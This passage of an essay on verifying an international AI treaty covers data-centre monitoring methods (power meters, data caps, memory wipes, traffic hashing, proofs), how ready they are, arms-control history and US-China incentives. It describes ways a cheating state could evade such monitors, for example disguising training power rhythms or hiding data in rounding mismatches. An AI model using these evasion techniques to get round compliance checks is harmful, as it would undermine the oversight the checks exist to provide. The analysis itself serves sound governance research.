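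Agreements would also have to deal with many more potential developers. One commenter on MIRI's treaty asked how governments would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. A MIRI team member replied that governments could deny the cartel chips and that few people have the necessary skills. Both answers would fail if ordinary computers were enough and AI systems could supply the skills.

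## How declared data centres could be monitored, and how soon

Most of the world's AI chips sit in data centres that states could declare, so a government that wanted to cheat might do it inside one of them. If 0.5% of all chips are hidden, the declared chips have about 200 times as much computing power as the hidden ones. Unless monitoring makes forbidden training on the declared chips at least 200 times slower, a cheating government would do better to use them. *Additional research for Plan A* gives a range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the hidden share. The slowdown would have to be about 1,000-fold at the low end and 70-fold at the high end. Slowing training on declared chips further would gain little, because the hidden chips would then be the bigger danger.

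### Switching chips off and metering their power

The crudest approach is to switch the chips off and check that they stay off. Inspectors can seal the racks (the cabinets that hold the servers), install cameras and put a meter on the power supply. At full load, 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, so a reading of 0.1 megawatts means that at most about 140 could be running at that load. Inspectors must also check that the site has no second power supply. These checks reveal nothing about the owner's models or code. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if states allowed access.

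Leaving chips idle is expensive. If Colossus 2, a $36 billion investment, lasts five years, each idle day wastes about $20 million, not counting lost sales. Governments will therefore want to keep chips running, at least for inference.

A power meter may also help show whether a site that stays on is training a model. When thousands of chips train one model, they all calculate and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Power use during inference has no such rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect the rhythm of training. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter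 needs to take only two readings a second.

They also tried eight disguises. The best one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model. This is far less than a 200-fold slowdown, so the meter is useful mainly for detecting cheating.

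Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. In an informal test on a single chip, an AI-written program trained a small network while shaping the chip's power use into the outline of a reclining man. Controlling a whole data centre's power use this way would be much harder, but inspectors probably shouldn't rely on a power meter alone.

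### Limiting the data that flows between racks

Chips that train a model together have to send each other updates to its parameters. At one byte per parameter, an update to a trillion-parameter model is a terabyte. Text inference needs to move only questions and answers. Inspectors could exploit this difference by removing the fast cables between racks and capping the data that each rack can send or receive.

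| Data rate per rack | Time to send a one-terabyte update |
|---|---|
| 400 GB/s (today's fast cables) | 2.5 seconds |
| 100 MB/s (ordinary internet speed) | 2.8 hours |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours |
| 100 KB/s | 116 days |

The lowest cap comes from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an April 2026 post arguing for measures governments could install at short notice. The post estimates from Google's published totals that a rack takes in only about 20 KB of text a second. Real traffic is bulkier, since each token in a streamed answer travels with about 200 bytes of packaging, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) notes. If every token carried that much, Google's average rack would need about 1.2 MB/s. A cap of 10 MB/s would therefore barely affect text services, while 100 KB/s would force companies to change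 how they send answers. Either cap would make it hard to generate video.

Caps are cheap and reveal nothing about what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think caps need only minor changes to existing technology, and according to the April post, governments could probably install them securely with a year's notice.

But developers have learned to train with much less communication. According to the post, Google researchers exchanged updates about 2,000 times less often with little loss of quality, and others have compressed updates about 100-fold. By one rough calculation, a 10 MB/s cap would slow the training of a trillion-parameter model by a factor of only about ten. That calculation is based on a training run with just 20 groups of chips, so nobody knows whether it would hold for the thousands of racks in a large data centre.

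Reinforcement learning makes caps even weaker. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and its developer updates it using the attempts that scored well. Most of the computing power goes to making the attempts, which is inference. A state could run the attempts in declared data centres and update the model on hidden chips. According to the post, today's prototypes of these checks would hardly slow training.

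He or she then sets three thresholds, and thinks meeting any one of them would probably make training with current methods impractical:

- inspectors wipe the servers' memory every few minutes;
- inspectors can account for all but 0.01% of the data that leaves the servers;
- inspectors can show that declared work uses more than 95% of the chips' computing power or memory.

Developers would probably need at least a year to find a way round these measures. The author thinks developers might find one much sooner if AI systems were already doing the research.

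### Wiping memory

A memory wipe deletes anything a cheat has stored on the servers, such as a partly trained model. Inspectors send the servers a starting number, and the servers use it to generate random-looking data until their memory is full. The inspectors then ask for the data at randomly chosen locations, and allow too little time to generate it again. Servers that keep answering correctly must have stored the data, which leaves almost no room for anything else. The owner then reloads an approved model. The rival learns only how much memory the servers have.

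samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes early tests by Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm. The engineers first wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory in a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer. They then measured the speed of the method on Nvidia H200 chips and calculated that a tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes. Including the tray's disks would raise that to more than 24 hours. This figure is also an extrapolation, from a one-terabyte disk that took an hour and a half to fill.

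Even the 24-hour wipe would be incomplete, because disks have spare capacity that ordinary software can't reach. One reader calculated that this capacity could exceed 100 terabytes in a full rack, enough to store about 100 models with a trillion parameters each.

A daily 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of a data centre's time, which its owner could probably accept. But a wipe that long can't be repeated every few minutes, so wiping alone doesn't meet the April post's threshold. Adding a cap on the data rate would help, because between daily wipes a rack could take in 864 gigabytes of unapproved data at 10 MB/s but less than 9 gigabytes at 100 KB/s. Amodo Design plans to look at wiping only part of a system at a time and at keeping disks outside the trays. The April post rates wiping as the least practical of its five methods at a year's notice.

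### Recording traffic and repeating random samples

Inspectors could also check that the answers leaving a data centre came from the model its owner declared. They would record the traffic, pick a few answers at random and run the declared model on the same questions.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that records traffic without revealing it to the rival. It sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and calculates hashes, short codes that change completely if anyone alters the data. The rival receives only the hashes. The owner keeps the data and has to produce it if the rival challenges a particular hash. Glass splitters in the cables let each side see what the other's equipment is sending, so neither has to trust a processor that the other built.

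Random sampling reduces the number of records that need checking. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. The same formula applies to insiders who might expose a project.

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of detecting an operator who falsifies 0.1% of records. If the operator falsifies only 0.01%, inspectors need about 32,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre.

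A matching record shows that the declared program ran, but that program could be doing forbidden training. Two possible solutions are to allow only models and software from an approved list, or to limit the size of each job. A size limit could work because answering a question a million tokens long takes about two megabytes of text and little computing, while training on a trillion tokens takes about a million times more of both.

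Suppose the agreement limits each job to a million tokens and inspectors repeat one job in every 1,000. If repeating a job takes ten times as much computing as the original run, these checks might use about 1% of the site's computing power. An operator could expect to run about 1,000 forbidden jobs before being caught. Training on a trillion tokens would take a million such jobs, and the chance that inspectors would miss all of them is effectively zero.

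Even when nobody cheats, answers don't always match. Chips round their arithmetic slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, and one small difference can change the rest of an answer. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which a model asked the same question 1,000 times gave 80 different answers. *DiFR* offers a way to compare answers despite these differences, but inspectors still have to accept some mismatches, and a cheat can hide data among them.

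According to the April post, current prototypes leave about 1% of traffic unexplained, 100 times the author's threshold. Taking more samples wouldn't solve this, because each false answer would look like an ordinary rounding difference. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 200,000 chips at full capacity could use this unexplained traffic to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

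Reproducing answers exactly would remove the slack. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that most causes of these differences stay fixed while a model is running. The main exception is the number of requests a chip processes together. If the operator records that number, a repeated answer either matches exactly or fails the check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has already published software that produces identical answers each time, reportedly with little loss of speed.

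It's harder to decide who should own the computer that repeats the jobs. If the inspectors own it, they can see the company's model, its methods and its customers' conversations. Physical isolation might limit leaks to about a kilobit a second. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take 250 years to leak, but a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. If the company owns the computer, its secrets are safe, but inspectors can't see what program the computer runs.

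*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a neutral data centre that both states would build and guard, where neither could see the other's data. Scher and Thiergart call the same idea "a tall order". Cankaya and colleagues' device is much easier to build, and they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. At full scale, the device would still need a trusted place to rerun the data centre's jobs, and guards to ensure that the data centre had no other connections.

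### Proofs that reveal nothing

Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need for a neutral data centre, because they let a company prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's parameters. But the proofs are slow to produce, and in an informal test on very small models, producing one took over a million times as long as the original computation. The test kept the models' parameters secret but not their design.

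Sampling may make even this practical. A data centre that set aside 0.1% of its computing power could prove one token in every billion. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a large site has 200,000 chips, each generating 2,000 tokens a second. Such a site could produce about 35,000 proofs a day, so the 3,200 checks needed to catch an operator falsifying 0.1% of its output would take a little over two hours.

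This could be far too optimistic. Some specialists think each proof would also have to cover all the text that came before the token. With 10,000 tokens of earlier text, the site could produce only three or four proofs a day, and 3,200 would take two and a half years. The person who ran the test thinks companies could avoid this by publishing hashes of the model's intermediate results, although each undetected false step could then carry more hidden data. Specialists also expect methods that need less computation soon. Proofs are promising, but negotiators can't count on them until someone tests them on a large model.

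Other proof methods are already much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that uses traces of a model's internal activity and takes milliseconds instead of minutes. It covers only inference, and only by a model that has already been trained correctly. Improving proofs is a mathematical problem with a clear measure of success, so AI research systems might speed it up more than they speed up the manufacture of new equipment.

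### Combining six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of compliance checks, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. Three depend on people, and the other three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually be enough to verify compliance on its own, but that a determined state could probably get round the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems.

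If each of the three technical layers independently missed a tenth of violations, together they would miss one in 1,000. But network recorders and sensors may both depend on the same trusted computers to analyse their data. If a state had a 5% chance of secretly controlling those computers, most of the benefit of combining these two layers would disappear.

The security features inside chips are the hardest to evaluate. Some chips can already run a program in a protected area and sign a record of what ran. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could provide such records for inference within two to three years, because cloud providers already have the hardware and mainly need to connect it to their AI services. Checking a training run this way is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that detailed checks aren't yet possible without seeing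 the customer's code or data.

A rival would also have to trust the chip. China might worry that Nvidia could help an American company forge records, and the United States might have the same worry about Huawei. The Oxford report says nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. New security features would take several years to reach a significant share of the world's chips. The report therefore considers equipment outside the chip more promising, because it can use older, simpler components that both sides can inspect.

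Sampling could also help inspectors look for banned research done through inference. If 1% of a company's AI use were forbidden research, a random sample of 320 jobs would very probably include some of it, but someone would still have to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse work that violates an agreement. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of work, but could be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

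### When the tools could be ready

Estimates range from no time at all to several years, mostly because they describe different tools.

| Source | What would be ready | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors and cameras | None |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Monitoring devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused work |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | Caps on data, and probably repeated samples | One year |
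| Plan A | Equipment to check what data centres are doing | One to two years |
| Scher and Thiergart | One design for a secure processor to attach to existing chips | Less than two years, then installation |
| *Beyond Training* | Signed records of inference | Two to three years |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Detailed rules on computing in data centres | A few years |

A United Nations brief from June 2025 is more optimistic. It lists the split of computing power between training and inference among the things states could verify then or soon. The Oxford report, published a month later, rates rules on data centre computing as unverifiable at the time but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The Oxford rating seems more realistic for a rival that is trying to cheat, because the April post found so much wrong with the prototypes almost a year later.

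These periods begin when the work starts. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years. Those two years have passed, and one reviewer of Plan A's methods could find little progress on it by August 2026. The April post's author, however, later became more optimistic and expected prototypes of some measures within months.

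In July 2026, leading figures at AI companies asked the US government to support verification tools. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which Amodo Design wrote afterwards, describes two projects that have begun some of this work. Amodo is building a pilot that records traffic and repeats samples on a rack of H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification tools on H100 servers against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results should be more useful than a developer's own demonstration.

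These projects are far smaller than an agreement would need. 80,000 Hours reports that Plan A's initial equipment would cost several billion dollars, and that verification would then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. For a site like Colossus 2, that is $36 million to $360 million. Even the higher figure is less than the cost of leaving the site idle for three weeks. Governments can afford these tools, but they can't make up for lost testing time by spending more. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by Plan A's own assessment, many of the essential systems don't exist yet.

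Researchers are also still working out what the United States and China would accept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) describes verification mechanisms of varying maturity and calls for more testing and for discussions with governments and companies.

The claim that verification won't keep pace is therefore wrong for a halt that switches chips off, because inspectors could begin as soon as states let them in. It looks much stronger for an agreement that keeps chips running. Plan A's estimate implies that a serious programme begun in January 2027 would have its equipment ready in 2028 or early 2029, while the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. States could shorten the gap by developing the equipment before they agree on any limits. They could also sign before the equipment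 is ready and keep some chips off until then, but that would be expensive.

### What people would still have to decide

Even good tools will regularly produce false alarms. If inspectors ran Kimpson and colleagues' day-long power test on 1,000 power supplies every day, its 0.1% false alarm rate would produce about one false alarm a day. Real violations would probably be much rarer, so most alarms would be false. Somebody would have to investigate each one, hear the operator's explanation and decide whether to believe it. Engineers at the data centre could help by explaining what a model was for and who ordered it, since a meter may show only that the model was trained there.

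Friedman argues that even a system designed for states that distrust each other requires a lot of trust. The parties have to accept the initial count of chips, the rules for classifying what chips do, the standard of evidence and the body that settles disputes. An appendix to *AI 2040* describes ways Plan A could fail, and in several of them the monitoring works but people respond badly. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, and officials approve risky projects because they want them to succeed.

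States could agree on some responses in advance. Under MIRI's proposal, for example, owners would have to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify, which gives owners a strong reason to explain an alarm quickly. But an official still has to order the response, and a government that has already investigated hundreds of false alarms could easily dismiss a real one.

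## Arms control windows that closed, and some that opened

States have tried before to limit technologies that were becoming harder to monitor. During the Cold War, inspectors could at first have verified two proposed agreements, but verification became nearly impossible while governments were still arguing about them. Other agreements became possible later, and governments signed one with no verification.

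### Bomb material that nobody could count

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and five days later it proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and give states three months to destroy them, but did not provide for inspectors. In 1947 it offered inspections, but the inspectors could only recommend punishment to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

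In 1946 there was little to count, since the United States had about ten bombs and the Soviet Union had none. By 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 and the Soviet Union roughly 200. Either could have hidden some of its bombs, or the material for more, since a bomb needs only about six kilograms of plutonium.

In the spring of 1955, the American and Soviet governments both acknowledged that nuclear disarmament would be hard to verify. In March, American delegates told a UN subcommittee that it had become hard to account fully for past nuclear production. In May, the Soviet Union conceded in a proposal that states could evade international control and make bombs in secret. At a National Security Council meeting on 26 May, Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, recommended that the United States stop proposing to eliminate nuclear weapons (National Security Council,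 1955). In July, Eisenhower told the Geneva summit that his government knew of no inspection method that could make certain the weapons were gone. According to a later article in the bulletin of the IAEA, the international nuclear inspection agency, a country with a large arsenal could easily conceal a significant part of it.

The window for verified abolition of nuclear weapons had closed by 1955, so it was too late to try again, but the delay didn't cause the first attempt to fail. Talks had stalled by 1948, when there were still few bombs, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would accept the order of steps the other proposed, and the Soviet Union was already building its own bomb.

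They could still negotiate about other things, and Stassen suggested concentrating on bombers, missiles, and warning of surprise attack. He wasn't very worried that the Soviet Union might smuggle a few bombs to China, because the United States would keep its own large arsenal. Plan A tolerates some hidden chips for a similar reason.

Another proposal, which a delegate described at the United Nations, was to control future production of bomb material first and estimate past production later. The United States formally proposed this cutoff in 1957. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010), a collection of declassified documents, shows why the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet ambassador asked why Moscow should accept when the Americans had been producing bomb material for five years longer, and Moscow rejected a cutoff until it had caught up. A production freeze keeps a state that is behind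 from catching up, even if inspectors can verify the freeze.

An American report said in 1960 that a new machine for enriching uranium, the centrifuge, would be easier to conceal than the huge gaseous diffusion plants then in use. Modern centrifuges need about a fiftieth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion does, so they are perhaps the closest historical match to algorithms that reduce the computing power AI needs. An Iranian opposition group exposed the secret plant at Natanz in 2002, before it had begun enriching uranium, but North Korea kept a centrifuge plant hidden from inspectors until it showed one to visiting American scientists in 2010. Nuclear inspections continued, but inspectors could no longer assume that a country had no enrichment programme just because it had no large plant using a lot of electricity.

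### How inspectors reconstructed South Africa's programme

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It admitted in 1993 that the bombs had existed. IAEA inspectors then had to work out whether the government had declared all of its bomb-grade uranium. They compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the material that remained, and questioned people who had worked on the programme. The figures didn't match at first, but the inspectors eventually found no sign of a hidden stock.

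The inspectors' work in South Africa was feasible because the programme was small and the government wanted them to believe it. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published an account of its own plutonium, about 111 tonnes. Its records and its measured stocks differed by 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5%, which is enough for more than 400 bombs, even though the department was not trying to deceive anyone. The same percentage error in South Africa would have amounted to about a seventh of a bomb.

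It would be hard to account for chips made before an AI agreement, as it was for plutonium in 1955. Inspectors would have an easier job with chips in one respect, because chips need power and wear out, while plutonium can be stored for thousands of years. But the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability has fallen by two-thirds every year, unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb, so a violator would need fewer hidden chips over time.

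### Warheads under the nose cone

In August 1968 the United States began testing missiles that could carry several warheads and aim each at a different target, known as MIRVs. Satellites could count missile silos but couldn't see how many warheads were inside each nose cone. Flight tests were much easier to observe, because radar could follow the warheads as they separated. A ban on those tests might have stopped MIRVs without anyone inspecting the inside of a missile, since no military would want to depend on a design it had never flown.

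That would only have worked before testing was complete. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, fifteen months after the first tests. In 1970 the United States offered to ban both testing and deployment, but it demanded on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union proposed instead to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let its engineers catch up. American satellites couldn't have verified the production ban. The United States deployed its first MIRVs that June.

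The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I in 1972. It limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The following year, the Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs, multiple warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. By the end of the decade, each country had added thousands of warheads without a comparable increase in missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what MIRVs would lead to.

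This case supports the idea of an expiry date better than the Baruch Plan does. Verification depended on one visible stage of development, and the United States finished that stage within about two years. Training a frontier AI model is a similarly visible stage, but once it is finished, the owner can copy the model onto a portable drive.

But the window for limiting MIRVs partly reopened when the START treaty of 1991 allowed inspectors to look at a sample of missiles and count the warheads on each. By then both governments were willing to permit this. Inspectors can count the warheads left on a missile after a government removes some, but they have no comparable way to show that a government has deleted every copy of an AI model.

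### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Seismology is the clearest case of a window that opened. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the early 1963 dispute over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of a scientific calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

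Opponents of a complete test ban also pointed out that a state could cheat by muffling a nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but using it would have required suitable rock, a huge excavation and a way to hide other traces. Critics assumed this would be easy, while supporters assumed it would be hard. Critics and supporters of an AI agreement may well make similarly opposed assumptions about how many chips a state could hide.

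Instruments improved over the following decades. The international Group of Scientific Experts spent twenty years testing methods that went into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 2006 the treaty's unfinished monitoring network detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than a kiloton. Political obstacles remained despite better detection. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force, although the five recognised nuclear powers had all stopped testing by the end of 1996.

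Seismologists had a great advantage over AI inspectors, because their instruments improved between 1963 and 1996 while the signal from a one-kiloton explosion stayed the same. An AI inspector's tools would have to improve faster than the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls. Daley wants the United States and China to start testing verification tools together, perhaps unofficially, before they negotiate a treaty, and to work in short cycles rather than over two decades.

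### Inspectors at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987 even though the missiles it covered were harder to see than older ones. The missiles were small and rode on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not keep track of them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) traces how the two governments reached a deal.

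In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections at any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, fearing that inspectors would learn about missiles the treaty didn't cover. American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might see stealth technology and radar.

The second round began in 1985. The United States narrowed its demand for permanent factory monitoring to a single production site. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Americans knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought they would detect enough of them. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

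The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

*Verification for International AI Governance* cites the INF Treaty as a case where new verification methods gave governments more options. A new leader in Moscow also mattered. Vaynman has since written a book on how leadership changes and unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). The timing of such changes is hard to control, so it helps to have a workable inspection method ready. The factory sensor is a good model for AI monitoring because it let inspectors check one thing without revealing anything else. Checking missiles was much easier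 than monitoring AI would be, though, because engineers can't make a missile smaller by changing its software.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it set up no inspectorate. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action.

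The United States gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, and it had nuclear weapons and saw little military need for biological ones. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme through Biopreparat. Iraq signed in 1972 and built biological weapons in the 1980s, before ratifying the treaty.

The Biological Weapons Convention did achieve something. Nearly every country has joined, governments no longer defend owning biological weapons, and when Russia admitted to the Soviet programme in 1992, it had to describe it as a violation. The convention may also have kept some countries from starting programmes, though nobody can know how many. Governments tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the attempt collapsed in 2001. Daley blames disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls,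 as well as the technology.

An unverified treaty can be worth signing when most governments don't much want the weapon. It gives poor protection against a rival that does want it, and may help that rival by persuading other countries to stop developing the weapon. An unverified limit on AI would therefore be risky as long as the United States and China both want advanced AI.

### Inspections that reveal too much

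Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare, even though arms races are so expensive, because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see things that would help their own government in a war. They don't think fear of secret cheating is enough to explain the rarity, since a state could let inspectors go wherever they like. A deal has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information than keep the deal.

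Their model can be simplified by ignoring the difference in value between present and future benefits. Cheating is then not worthwhile if:

chance of detection ≥ [λ(G − S) − k] ÷ [(1 − λ)S]

Here λ is the chance that a round of cheating succeeds before the other state can respond, and *k* is the cost of that round. *G* is the cheater's gain from success, and *S* is the benefit of the deal, which the cheater loses once the other state finds out. With invented values of *G* = 5, *S* = 1 and *k* = 0.1, inspectors need a 33% chance of detecting a round of cheating that has a 10% chance of success. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, they need an 88% chance of detecting it.

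AI that speeds up research would raise λ, and a larger prize would raise *G*. Either change would raise the level of detection a deal needs, while the level of access a state can safely allow may stay the same. The window closes when the necessary detection requires more access than a state can safely allow.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, each state would learn of cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This assumes that enough access can make detection nearly certain, which is plausible for battleships but much less so for a few people improving algorithms on ordinary computers.

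The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships and other large warships without inspectors, because shipyards took years to build them in plain view. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to let them in. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the navy minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". A state short of AI chips might refuse inspections for the same reason.

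Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and at the office that guarded Saddam Hussein, which had also been responsible for hiding the programmes. Saddam feared that inspectors would help the United States overthrow him, with reason, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI agreement that treats refusing inspection as a violation could repeat this mistake unless it gives states a safer way to prove they are complying.

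The inspecting state sometimes wants the extra information. Burr's documents show Eisenhower arguing in 1960 that checks on a production cutoff would give the United States "broad access all through the Soviet Union".

### Telling military use from civilian use

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, explain why this conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. They compared 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike, and they will also see many unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

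| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements face few technical obstacles | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

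A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree to freeze their missile forces, but eight years later SALT I succeeded. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the rockets had changed too. Early Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 missiles sat in silos, and space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. Both explanations are probably right. AI companies might be able to make inference similarly easy to tell apart from training by building separate data centres for it, without the fast cables that training normally uses.

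Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join cyber weapons and drones in the group of technologies where agreements fail. They suggest that governments restrict harmful behaviour instead of the technology, but accept that governments would then be responding after the damage. However, they are mainly considering military AI systems, and the 24 technologies they tested their theory on exclude components such as microprocessors, so the test covered nothing much like a limit on AI chips.

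Daley places large training clusters between missile silos, which are easy to see, and fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Where AI belongs in that range seems to depend on what an agreement restricts.

| What the agreement restricts | Can inspectors tell a violation from permitted use? | What else would they see? | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running any large cluster | Easily, with a power meter | Very little | Missile silos |
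| Training in data centres that stay on | Perhaps, with new equipment | Commercial and military work on the same chips | The INF factory gate |
| Using finished models for AI research | With difficulty | Users' questions and research plans | Biotechnology |
| Improving algorithms | Barely | The companies' most valuable secrets | Biotechnology |

By this measure, a halt's chip provisions are much more promising than its research ban. An agreement that leaves data centres running needs something like the factory sensor.

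### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Better tools could also make an AI agreement harder to accept. An inspector's AI might use power and network records to detect a forbidden training run, but also to work out how fast a laboratory is progressing or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. A government would also have to consider what a more capable AI could learn from those records in ten years. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads governments to share less data, the remaining doubt leads critics to demand more access, and greater access increases the fear. Methods that reveal only whether a country is complying could slow this down, but he thinks some leakage is unavoidable.

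Timing also matters more for AI than for missiles. Inspectors who found a hidden missile could usually still demand its destruction, but discovering a training run after the state has finished and copied the model is too late. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious runs.

His most serious doubt is whether the comparison holds. Some nuclear agreements worked because each superpower accepted that the other could destroy it, so a small lead was worth little. A lead in AI might become permanent, and a country that expected to win one would have little reason to give its rival even a warning. The Soviet Union refused a production cutoff while it was behind, and the United States kept testing MIRVs while it was ahead. The United States now has most of the world's AI computing power, so both obstacles could arise again.

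## Whether the United States, China and other states could agree

### What each government would gain and give up

The United States would give up more by signing, because it is ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Trump has said that beating China matters most in the AI race (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

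China's position would depend on the agreement. Plan A sets the same rising limit for both countries, so China would draw level with the United States, which has about seven times its AI computing power. A halt would let each country keep running the models it already has. This would preserve the American lead, much as the production cutoff proposed in 1957 would have preserved the American lead in nuclear bomb material.

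A rough calculation shows how much a government would have to fear a race before it preferred a tie. Suppose it values winning at 1, losing at −1, a tie at 0, and a disaster that ruins everyone at −10. These values are invented. If *p* is its chance of winning a race that doesn't end in disaster, and *d* is the chance that the race does, signing is better when:

10d > (1 − d)(2p − 1)

| Chance of winning | Signing is better if the risk of disaster is above |
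|---|---|
| 90% | 7% |
| 80% | 6% |
| 60% | 2% |
| 50% or less | zero |

A country that expects to lose the AI race would accept a tie even if it had no fear of AI, so an agreement depends mostly on how much the leading country fears AI. It also depends on how bad the leading country thinks a disaster would be. A US president who thought a disaster only twice as bad as losing to China, and who expected to win with 80% probability, would sign only if the risk of disaster were above 23%.

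A freeze changes the calculation for the country that is behind. Suppose a halt would give China a payoff of −0.3 instead of 0, and China thinks it has a 40% chance of winning. It would then sign only if it put the risk of disaster above 1%. That threshold is low, but a government that doesn't take the danger seriously would put the risk below it.

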